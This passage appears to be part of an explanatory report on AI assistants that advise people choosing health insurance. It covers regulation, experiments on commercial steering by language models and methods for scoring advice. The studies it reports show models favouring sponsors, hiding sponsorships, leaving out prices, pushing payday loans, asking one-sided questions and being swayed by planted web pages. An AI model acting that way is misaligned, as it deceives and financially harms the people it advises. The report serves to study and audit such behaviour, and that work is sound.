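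The problem can arise without such a formula. Suppose a broker tests two versions of an assistant and keeps whichever brings in more revenue. If one version describes Medicare Advantage more favourably, the broker will tend to keep it, and the staff who chose it may never know why it earned more. eHealth compared its voice agent with human screeners by enrolment rates, a measure that could reward this kind of drift.

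Advertising is another source of income. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States who use the free version or the cheapest subscription, and the test began in February. The ads are labeled and appear below the answers. OpenAI said that ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations, and that ads wouldn't appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Anthropic said in February that Claude would carry no ads.

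OpenAI's exclusion should cover most conversations about choosing a health plan, since people usually mention their illnesses or medicines. It's less clear whether it covers someone who asks only when enrolment ends or how a broker works. An ad can also create a conflict of interest without changing ChatGPT's answer. If ChatGPT gives neutral advice and the user then clicks on a broker's ad below it, the broker has the usual reasons to steer them. OpenAI can also change the policy at any time, because the exclusion is the company's own promise.

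Whether models actually favour sponsors when a company tells them to is a separate question, which researchers have tested directly.

### Which rules apply to an AI adviser

The existing rules mostly cover people and companies that sell insurance, so much depends on whether an AI adviser's owner does.

Agents who sell Medicare Advantage or Part D plans must hold a state licence and score at least 85% on a yearly test. Most states base their licensing laws on a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' organisation. The act requires a licence to "sell, solicit or negotiate" insurance. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. Negotiating includes advising a buyer on a policy's terms, but only if the adviser also sells insurance or obtains it for buyers.

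A chatbot that explains deductibles and takes no money from insurers probably needs no licence. A broker's chatbot that recommends a Humana plan and opens the application does much of what a licensed agent does. The broker has a licence, but software can't take the licensing exam, and the model act is unclear on whether a licensed person must review each recommendation. Brokers can avoid the question by having a licensed agent handle the sale, as eHealth does. General chatbots are harder to classify, because "you should apply for this Humana plan" sounds like soliciting even when nobody has paid for the recommendation.

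Medicare's marketing rules also cover organisations that insurers or brokers pay to find customers, so they would probably apply to a chatbot company that sold leads. They probably wouldn't apply to a company that earned nothing from insurers, even if its chatbot gave bad advice.

Those rules have just become looser. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule*, a law firm's summary, describes a "comprehensive rollback" of marketing safeguards. Agents no longer have to wait 48 hours between getting a customer's written agreement to discuss plans and holding the sales meeting (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Agents who don't sell every plan must still say so, but AARP explains that since October 2026 they can do it at any point before discussing benefits, instead of in the first minute of a call. Agents also no longer have to mention SHIP, so fewer customers will hear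 about its free, neutral help.

Mulcahy, writing for CMS, warns insurers that forcing people through a decision tool before they can reach an enrolment form could be misleading, and that a tool showing only some of an insurer's plans could break the rules for its website. These warnings would apply to an insurer's AI assistant that customers had to use before reaching the form. They don't cover how a general chatbot should rank plans from different insurers.

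The kickback law is broader, because it applies to anyone who takes payment for recommending something that a federal health programme pays for. If Casper's reading holds, an AI company that took money to recommend one Medicare Advantage plan over another could face the same kind of claim as the brokers. Such claims may no longer be possible against human or AI advisers if the defendants' reading prevails.

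The marketplace has the clearest rule on rankings. Brokers whose websites enrol people in HealthCare.gov plans can't use higher pay from an insurer as a reason to recommend a plan or list it more prominently. They must also explain how they arrive at their recommendations. A broker's AI assistant on such a site should have to meet the same standard, though the rule was written for lists of plans and a conversation has no fixed order. A general chatbot that discusses plans but doesn't enrol anyone seems to fall outside the rule.

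Regulators have also tried to control who can sell on the marketplace. In September 2026, CMS announced that it would register no new brokers for six months, citing fraud (Marketplace, *Lawsuit challenges freeze on new health insurance brokers ahead of open enrollment*, 2026). A trade association sued, arguing that the government should have sought public comment first (Pifer Parduhn, *Trade association sues Trump administration over ACA broker, agent freeze*, 2026). A judge lifted the freeze in early November, allowing new brokers to begin training immediately (Hughes, *Judge sides with ACA brokers, lifts moratorium on new registrations*, 2026). A freeze on brokers doesn't stop people from asking a chatbot for advice, and may encourage them to do so.

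Federal law on deceptive advertising could apply to any AI company that misleads people about who pays it. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that the site promised objective rankings but sold higher positions. A company whose chatbot called its advice unbiased while favouring paying insurers could face much the same complaint.

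Insurance complicates this, because another federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, leaves much of the business of insurance to the states. The FTC has still acted against companies that find customers for health insurers, and in 2025 it reached a $45 million settlement with one of them, MediaAlpha. But it's unclear which of a chatbot's activities count as the business of insurance, and whether labelling an ad is enough if the answer above it also favours the advertiser. These laws also don't require an adviser to find the cheapest suitable plan, so a chatbot that takes no money and honestly recommends a dominated plan could comply with all of them.

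## Experiments on commercial steering by AI assistants

A company that earns more from one health plan than from another could tell its AI assistant to favour the first. Researchers have tested how models respond to instructions like this, and how people respond to the models, but they used flights, books and other goods. There seems to be no such experiment on health plans, so none of the percentages below is an estimate for health insurance. The nearest thing is *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, in which the law firm Husch Blackwell asked a chatbot about buying car insurance. The firm calls the exercise unscientific and did it to explore the grey areas of AI regulation, not to measure steering.

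### A hint about which airlines pay

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, which a company writes and users don't normally see, listed airlines that paid the company and encouraged the model to favour them, but didn't require it to. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, one from a sponsoring airline and one that cost about half as much. The expensive flight resembles a dominated plan, because the two flights differed mainly in price.

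Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Rewording the hint made no clear difference. Even when the user could afford only the cheap flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

The models also recommended the sponsored option more often to users whose jobs and circumstances suggested they were well off. They did so 64.1% of the time for these users, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poor. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

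To separate concern for the user from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this model:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's income. If the sponsored flight costs $700 more, that is 14% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β is much less likely to recommend it to the poorer person. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

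Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by no more than 5 percentage points at any level of wealth.

If newer models behave like this, limits on commissions might restrain an AI assistant less than a human agent. A human agent may not bother to push a plan for an extra $5, but a model that responds to being told who the sponsors are, regardless of how much they pay, could still push it.

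Wu and colleagues also told the models to serve only the customer. Most models then made fewer sponsored recommendations, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini made more, often over 90% of the time. It isn't obvious why. A company that gives its assistant such an instruction would still need to check how it affects the recommendations.

A fair objection is that the models were only doing what the company suggested. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* compares several of them to bad travel agents, but a human travel agent whose boss favoured certain airlines would probably sell more of those airlines' tickets too. The study shows what an assistant may do if its owner gives it such a hint, but it doesn't show that owners are giving these hints. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which confirmed that ChatGPT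 keeps its ads separate from its answers.

But the hint left the models free to recommend the cheap flight, and some usually did. A company's choice of model therefore affects how well its assistant will resist a conflict of interest.

### Hidden sponsors and harmful loans

In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user had already chosen an airline and asked to book it. Every model brought up a sponsored flight instead at least some of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stops, and the models more often misled people by leaving information out. When they suggested a sponsored flight, on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the flight's price 21% of the time.

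The most worrying test concerned payday loans, which are expensive short-term loans that can trap people in debt. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote well-known payday lenders if necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested one, while the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
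|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | About 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | About 69% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | About 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Models that did well on one measure did not always do well on the others. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these models to recommend the expensive flight, but when it did mention a sponsored flight, it almost never said that the airline was paying. GPT-5.1 suggested payday lenders 71% of the time but never promoted a sponsored study service to a student whose maths problem it could solve itself, while Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the service in 25% of its answers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date.

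Maier and colleagues repeated the tests with ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. In their version, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other flight cost $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to richer users. The open models suggested payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials.

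Both teams used AI models to judge the replies, and some of these numbers depend heavily on which model was the judge. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% according to GPT-4o, 65% according to gpt-oss-120b and 71% according to GPT-4o mini. The rate of hidden sponsorship was 33% according to GPT-4o and 5% according to gpt-oss-120b.

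Maier and colleagues measured the payday result by matching keywords rather than using an AI judge. They counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the model was warning against it. They read 30 replies and concluded that this error affected fewer than 2%, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%. Even that rate would leave the result looking very bad.

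### How shoppers respond

A biased recommendation does harm only if people follow it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether they do with 2,012 people who regularly read e-books. Each person picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

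Some people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to an assistant built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these three versions gave no warning, another included a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and the third had instructions to hide what it was doing.

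| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each person named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who noticed nothing counts as zero. In the version with open persuasion and no labels, only 22.3% of people thought the assistant was biased.

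Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little effect. People chose them slightly more often than chance would predict, but the difference from the search page could be random variation. The way the assistant talked about the books did change people's choices. An assistant could therefore list health plans in a fair order and still persuade people to choose the sponsored one.

Salvi and colleagues examined the conversations and found that the assistants praised the sponsored books and gave the other books short, flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations in which the assistant cast more doubt on the other books were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, while extra praise had no clear effect. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the doubts caused the choices. Still,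 doubts about the alternatives may be a more important warning sign for users than exaggerated praise.

All five models in Salvi and colleagues' study were about equally persuasive. This is surprising because Wu and colleagues' models differed so much, and Claude Opus 4.5 was tested in both studies. The reason may be that Salvi and colleagues explicitly told the assistants to persuade people. The stakes were also lower, because the sponsored books didn't cost twice as much as the others.

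The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so the study doesn't show that anyone was harmed. When the researchers offered people $1 to give up their book, about a third kept it, whether or not an assistant had persuaded them to choose it. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that an assistant had tried to persuade.

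People choosing a health plan might be harder to persuade than people choosing something to read, because they could lose thousands of dollars. Or they might be easier to persuade, because most people can't compare deductibles as easily as they can tell what they like to read.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did include harmful options. It gave people hypothetical financial decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. When the assistant had secret instructions to push a harmful option, people moved towards one in about 60% of cases. With a neutral assistant, they did so in either 28% or 36% of cases, as the paper's results section and summary give different figures. Giving the assistant a set of established psychological tactics didn't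 clearly increase the harm.

About 87% of the people who got financial advice from the simpler manipulative assistant still rated it helpful. Good reviews are therefore weak evidence that an assistant gives honest advice. Each group had only about 40 people, though, and none of them had money at stake.

### Why labels don't do much

Labelling paid recommendations, as companies already do with paid search results, may help somewhat. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% without a label and warning to 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1 point. The researchers also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

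Labels did help more people recognise which books the assistant was promoting. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the word "Sponsored" without connecting it to how the assistant argued. The label also didn't change the assistant's behaviour, and the assistant occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which people chose between two products with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, again without spending money. About 36% would have chosen the other product if the assistant had pushed that one instead. Around 61% noticed the steering, far more than in Salvi and colleagues' study, perhaps because steering is easier to notice with only two products. The assistant still influenced the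 people who noticed, though less strongly.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The study did not test advertising, but it also suggests that people can know about a bias and still not correct for it.

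People choosing a health plan might not know how to correct for commercial steering. Suppose an assistant recommends Plan B, which has a $3,000 premium, and labels it "Sponsored". Buyers who see the label have a reason to be suspicious, but they can't learn from it that Plan A would save them at least $600. For that, they need to see the total yearly cost of both plans.

### Asking only the convenient questions

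An assistant can also steer people before it recommends anything, by asking only about features on which the sponsored product does well. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had fixed, private preferences and had to choose between two products with opposite strengths. GPT-6 Sol asked one question about what mattered to the shopper, who answered truthfully. A separate model, which wasn't told which product was sponsored, then recommended one based on the answer.

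The recommender picked the sponsored product in 40% of the 40 cases when the question was neutral, and in 70% when Li told GPT-6 Sol to ask about that product's main strength but not its rival's. The one-sided question left 12 shoppers with a worse choice and none with a better one.

In an invented example, two Medicare Advantage plans have the same premium, network and medical cost sharing. The sponsored plan pays for dental care but excludes a drug that costs $400 a month. The other plan covers the drug for $50 a month but has no dental benefit. Ana and Ben each expect $600 of dental bills. Ana takes the drug, and Ben takes no medicines.

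The assistant asks both of them, "Which matters more to you, dental care or a gym membership?" Both say dental care, and the assistant recommends the sponsored plan.

| Yearly drug and dental costs | Sponsored plan | Other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who takes the drug | $4,800 | $1,200 |
| Ben, who takes no medicines | $0 | $600 |

The advice saves Ben $600 and costs Ana $3,600, although their conversations were identical. The assistant said nothing false, and its recommendation fits everything they told it. Ana has no reason to object unless she already knows that drug coverage varies between plans.

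This kind of steering is also hard for an auditor to detect. Li had an AI judge review 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions, and in all 20 it rated the final recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said. The judge spotted the problem only when it also marked whether the question covered the real trade-off. Even then, an auditor can't infer a motive from a missing question. An assistant might not ask about drugs because a sponsor benefits or because nobody designed it to ask.

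Li's results on ordinary commercial pressure are less alarming. When Li merely told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one of the products, the model still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of 40 cases, and its recommendations didn't change. Newer models may handle a mild hint better, or a hint may affect questions less than it affects recommendations. The test was small and artificial, with no human shoppers, so it isn't conclusive.

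A one-sided conversation may influence the model as well as the user. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models had to pick the product that best met a set of stated requirements. Adding reviews about features outside those requirements more than doubled the probability of picking an inferior product. Moving a review from the best product to the inferior one shifted the models' choices by about 17 percentage points, while replacing criticism with praise shifted them by only about 2. If the same is true of health plans, a long discussion of one plan's dental benefits could make a model more likely to recommend that plan, even if the discussion was critical.

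### Bias without a paying owner

An assistant whose owner takes no money from sellers can still favour some of them. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to choose among ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product had a well-known brand name and nine had invented names. The models chose the well-known brand in all 670 trials.

The preference was easy to overcome. When an invented brand was clearly better, the models chose it about 97% of the time. When its rating was higher by less than a tenth of a star, they chose the two brands about equally often. The results were similar for cables and batteries. A model that can identify the better plan might therefore favor a famous insurer only when the plans are about equally good, which would cost people little. But models often can't identify the better health plan, because a plan's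 total cost depends on the person and doesn't appear in the plan's description.

Sellers can also exploit the way models read descriptions. When Chu and Hou gave an invented brand authoritative claims, such as made-up clinical trial evidence, the brand beat the well-known one 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without the claims. Websites can also mislead assistants. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that planted pages got models to endorse a chosen product or claim in 0% to 31.4% of cases, depending on the model.

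These biases matter because people act on what assistants mention. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), which analysed people's browsing records, reports that an assistant's mention of a brand can attract people who had shown no interest in it. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who shopped with conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products.

Paid recommendations can also reach an assistant through the tools it uses to look things up. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. But of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for.

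Even when a tool labels an ad, the label goes to the model, which may not pass it on to the user. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test how often models pass the label on, but the rates of hidden sponsorship in Wu and colleagues' study suggest that models may often leave it out. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach a standard tag to each ad so that the app can display the label whatever the model writes. This would fix the missing labels, but labels have only a weak effect on people.

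### Asking for a table first

Users can do something about a biased assistant themselves. Maier and colleagues tested four short requests, each added to the user's message in the flight experiment. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
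| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, whichever AI judge marked the answers. But it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction did nearly as well without a table. Much of the benefit probably came from giving the model a clear rule. The experiment can't show how well a table would work by itself.

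This is a problem for health insurance, where "pick the cheapest" isn't a clear rule. Each flight had one price, which was already in the list. A model choosing the cheapest health plan might pick Plan A for its lower premium over the $2,000 version of Plan B, even for someone whose medical bills make B cheaper overall.

The table can also leave out the cost that matters most, which for Ana is what she would pay for her own drug. If she asks for a comparison of premiums, deductibles and dental benefits, the sponsored plan will look better in every row where the two plans differ, and a neat table might make her more confident in the wrong plan. She needs a row for her drug, and the assistant can't fill it in unless it asks what she takes.

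An assistant could also leave out whole plans. Maier and colleagues put both flights in the user's message, so the model couldn't leave one out. A real assistant usually finds the options itself. Even a neutral table of the plans a broker sells could omit the best one.

A better request for health insurance might ask the assistant to do the following before it recommends anything:

- ask about the user's medicines, doctors, income and expected care
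- list every plan available, including any it can't sell
- show each plan's total yearly cost in a healthy year and a very bad one, including the user's own medicines
- say which of the user's doctors each plan covers, and what it couldn't check

No one appears to have tested a request like this on health plans. Such a request would make a one-sided recommendation harder to hide, but the user would still have to trust the figures or check them.

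Most people also won't know to ask for a neutral table. Maier and colleagues wrote the requests themselves, so they tested how models respond to a good request without measuring how many people would make one. They suggest teaching people to do this in schools, which wouldn't reach someone choosing Medicare coverage this year. People who don't suspect the assistant of bias have little reason to ask, and fewer than a quarter of those facing unlabelled persuasion in Salvi and colleagues' experiment noticed any bias.

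The assistant's owner could solve this by showing everyone the table automatically, but an owner who profits from steering has little reason to. A general instruction to be fair may not be enough. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer, sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, compared with zero when the user asked for a table. The user's request was more specific, so an owner who required the table might get the same result.

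Salvi and colleagues suggest going further by separating the part of the system that makes recommendations from the company's commercial goals. That would prevent the kind of bias Wu and colleagues found, since the model couldn't favour a sponsor it has no information about. But Li's recommender had no such information either, and one-sided questions still led it to pick the sponsored product in 70% of cases. To protect people like Ana, the separation would also have to cover the part that chooses the questions.

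## How to score advice against what people actually pay

No published study appears to have tracked people's medical bills for a year after they chose a health plan with an AI assistant. The results of such a study would also be easy to misread, because luck affects how well advice turns out, and a fair score has to separate that luck from the quality of the advice.

### Good advice and bad luck

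Suppose someone is comparing Plan A with the version of Plan B that has a $2,000 premium. They have a 60% chance of $500 in medical bills next year, a 30% chance of $4,000 and a 10% chance of $20,000.

| Medical bills | Chance | Plan A | Plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 60% | $1,700 | $2,500 | A, by $800 |
| $4,000 | 30% | $3,600 | $3,200 | B, by $400 |
| $20,000 | 10% | $5,200 | $5,000 | B, by $200 |
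| Expected cost | | $2,620 | $2,960 | A, by $340 |

The expected cost is the average total yearly cost across the bills the person might face, weighted by how likely each seems when they choose a plan. For Plan A, it is 0.6 × $1,700 + 0.3 × $3,600 + 0.1 × $5,200 = $2,620. The realised cost is what the person actually pays, which under Plan A will be $1,700, $3,600 or $5,200.

An adviser who knows only these chances should recommend A, unless the person is very worried about risk. But there is a 40% chance that B will be cheaper. If the person has $4,000 of bills, A costs them $400 more than B. Anyone who looked only at that year would mark the advice wrong, and would mark a recommendation of B right even if the adviser had no good reason for it.

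Averaging over many people removes most of the luck. Among 100 people with these chances and unrelated illnesses, A's average saving would be between about $230 and $450 in 95% of years. A tester can also score the advice against the forecast, which gives an immediate result, but one only as accurate as the forecast.

Judging plan choices by forecasts instead of results can change the conclusion about how well people choose across a whole market. Heiss and colleagues found far more good choices in Part D when they judged them in advance than in hindsight.

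A single case can still expose some mistakes that don't depend on luck, such as an assistant saying that a plan covers someone's cardiologist when it doesn't.

### Four ways to score a recommendation

One number can't capture everything that matters about a recommendation, so a test should report at least four.

Some people can't do without a particular doctor or medicine. A plan is suitable for them only if it covers that doctor or medicine.

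failure rate = recommendations that miss a required doctor or drug ÷ recommendations to people who had a suitable plan available

A test should also distinguish wrong answers from refusals. In *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, 9% of the counsellors gave a wrong answer when mystery shoppers asked whether a doctor was in a plan's network, while most gave no real answer. An assistant that always guessed might give more right answers than the counsellors but also mislead more people.

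**Dominated plans.** Nobody should get a recommendation for a dominated plan, so this measure needs no forecast of a person's health.

dominated rate = dominated plans recommended ÷ recommendations from menus that include a dominated plan

The rate at which an assistant recommends dominated plans should count only the menus that include one. If 100 of 1,000 test menus include a dominated plan and the assistant recommends it 50 times, the rate is 50%, not 5%.

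**Overspending.** Let p(s) be the chance of each level of medical bills s, and C(j, s) the total yearly cost of plan j at that level. Then, for recommended plan r:

expected cost of plan j = Σ p(s) × C(j, s)

overspending = expected cost of r − lowest expected cost among the suitable plans

In the example, overspending is $340 if the assistant recommends B and zero if it recommends A. A test should report both the average overspending and how many people overspend by a large amount, because an average of $50 could mean that everyone overspends by $50 or that one person in 20 overspends by $1,000.

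A plan that excludes an expensive drug often looks cheap, so an unsuitable plan can have negative overspending. If the drug costs $400 a month, the tester should add $4,800 a year to the cost of any plan that excludes it. There is no such price to add when a plan excludes someone's doctor, so the tester has to count those failures separately.

**Overspending adjusted for risk.** Some people would happily pay more on average to avoid a very expensive year. The certainty equivalent accounts for this. It is the fixed yearly cost that a person would find exactly as bad as a plan's uncertain cost:

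certainty equivalent of plan j = (1 ÷ γ) × ln( Σ p(s) × e^(γ × C(j, s)) )

Here γ measures how much the person dislikes risk. Risk-adjusted overspending is the certainty equivalent of the recommended plan minus the lowest certainty equivalent among the suitable plans.

The tool that Gruber and colleagues studied used a γ of 0.0004 for every customer, because the exchange didn't allow questions about attitudes to risk. Someone with that value would pay about $550 to avoid a coin toss between losing nothing and losing $1,000. Liu and Sydnor tried values up to 0.002, which they consider extreme and which would raise that payment to about $717.

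| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $2,620 | $2,960 | A, by $340 |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 0.0004 | $2,947 | $3,095 | A, by $148 |
| Certainty equivalent, γ = 0.002 | $4,109 | $3,906 | B, by about $200 |

An extremely cautious person could therefore sensibly choose B at this premium, and a test based only on expected cost would wrongly score that choice as a mistake. But caution can't justify B at $3,000, because B then costs more than A whatever happens.

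Choosing γ for a particular person is hard, partly because people's answers about risk change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey that asked the same people the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. The financial crisis may explain some of the changes, but in a separate study, about a third of people also moved by at least two points on a 0–10 scale within six months.

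Bakshi and colleagues then asked seven current models how much of each household's savings to put in shares. They gave each model the same facts about a household twice, once with each of the household's answers about risk. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended portion in shares moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect might be smaller for health plans, since an assistant can recommend only the plans on offer. A tester should still score each recommendation at several values of γ and be most confident that it is a mistake when another plan is better at all of them.

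### Running past claims through every plan

All of these measures except the dominated rate and the failure rate need realistic medical bills. Insurers' claims records are the best source, because they list each visit, test and prescription.

The tool in Gruber and colleagues' study used two years of claims from about 1.2 million Medicare Advantage members. For each new customer, it found members whose age, sex and prescriptions in the first year were similar to the customer's. It then used their second-year claims to calculate what they would have paid under each available plan, given its deductible, copayments, formulary and out-of-pocket maximum. This gave a range of possible costs for the customer under each plan, and agents could see the average and the 20th and 80th percentiles.

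A tester could use the same method to score an assistant. The tester would pick a real person from the records and tell the assistant only what that person could have known at enrolment, such as their age, drugs, doctors and any planned surgery. After the assistant recommended a plan, the tester would use the person's actual claims from the following year to estimate what they would have paid under every plan on the menu. Repeating this for several thousand people would average out most of the luck.

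The consulting firm Milliman used claims in a similar way in 2020 to compare two methods of choosing a Medicare plan. One used only a person's current medicines, and the other also predicted their medical costs. The second method reduced out-of-pocket costs by an average of 10%. An assistant that asks about drugs but not about other care could miss a saving like this.

Medicare has its own calculator for plans' out-of-pocket costs, which CMS still refers to in its instructions for insurers' 2027 bids. CMS's *OOPC Resources* explains that the calculator estimates costs for the average member, so it can help compare plans in general but can't show whether an assistant gave good advice to someone who takes a $400-a-month drug.

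The hardest problem with replaying claims is that people change how much care they use when their plan changes. Suppose someone in Plan A skips a $600 scan because they haven't met the deductible. They spend $600 less, but they may be worse off. If a tester runs their claims through Plan B, the scan will still be missing, even though they might have had it under B's lower deductible.

A randomised trial in California suggests that moving to a more generous plan can lead people to use more care. *Health Plan Switching and Health Care Utilization* (2024) covers 42,470 households that had become eligible for much more generous silver plans. Emails about the plans raised enrolment in them by 3.1 percentage points and the share of households that visited a doctor or other practitioner over the next six months by 1.3 points. The emails had no detectable effect on prescriptions, emergency visits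 or hospital stays.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. If all the extra visits came from households that switched because of the emails, about 42% of those households would have to have seen a practitioner they otherwise wouldn't have. That seems too high, and the margin of error allows for a figure as low as 6%. To account for this uncertainty, a tester could repeat the calculation assuming people use somewhat more medical care under the generous plans, and check whether the best plan changes.

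Some prices will also be missing. A claim shows what one insurer paid a hospital, but another insurer may have negotiated a different price. If a plan refused to cover a drug and the person paid cash, there may be no claim. These gaps matter most when comparing plans from different insurers, so a tester can be more confident when both plans come from the same insurer.

Privacy is easier to manage. Claims can reveal a pregnancy, a mental illness or HIV, but the tester doesn't have to send them to an AI company. The assistant needs only a short description of the person, without a name or exact dates, and the tester can process the claims on a secure computer. A rare illness could still identify someone, so the tester may have to leave out or alter some cases.

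If the assistant and the tester use the same forecast of people's claims, the assistant can get a perfect score even when the forecast is badly wrong. Scoring the advice against people's actual claims from the following year avoids this, provided neither the assistant nor its calculator was trained on those records.

### Testing whether payment changes the advice

An assistant's advice can lead to little overspending on average and still favour whoever pays the assistant's owner. An auditor can test for this by keeping the customer and the menu of plans the same, changing who pays the owner, and checking whether the recommendation changes.

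The closest worked example comes from travel. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026; not Sydnor's co-author) tested a simulated travel agent built on a small language model and instructed to maximise the company's commission. The agent recommended packages of flights and hotels and wrote a short message about each one. A second model played the traveller. It read either the agent's message or a bare statement of the package's price, commission rate and extras, then rated how well the package seemed to fit, how much it trusted the message, and how risky and urgent the purchase seemed. A fixed formula combined these ratings with the package's value, its price and the traveller's budget to decide whether the traveller accepted.

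Liu compared the two messages for 143 pairings of a traveller and a package. The simulated travellers accepted 56.64% of the packages after reading the agent's message and 48.95% after reading the bare statement, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. Only 13 decisions changed, with 12 travellers accepting only after the agent's message and one only after the bare statement. Such an uneven split is unlikely to be chance. With a different model playing the traveller, the effect was 3.5 points, and 3.0 points in a larger run.

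All the travellers were simulated, so this result doesn't forecast what real travellers would do, and Liu doesn't claim that it does. Liu also chose cases in which the traveller was already close to accepting, so the effect across all customers would probably be smaller. More than half of the agent's messages were refusals or hedges, which failed one of Liu's own quality checks.

The messages also differed in style, with one written as sales talk and the other as a bare list of facts, so an enthusiastic message from an agent with no commission might have had a similar effect. For health plans, it matters more whether commission changes which package the agent recommends, but the test couldn't show this because each pair used the same package.

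An audit of a health insurance assistant should therefore cover the whole conversation, including the questions the assistant asks and the plan it picks. For each invented customer, the auditor could run the assistant:

- twice with no information about payments
- once with an instruction that Plan A's insurer pays more
- once with an instruction that Plan B's insurer pays more

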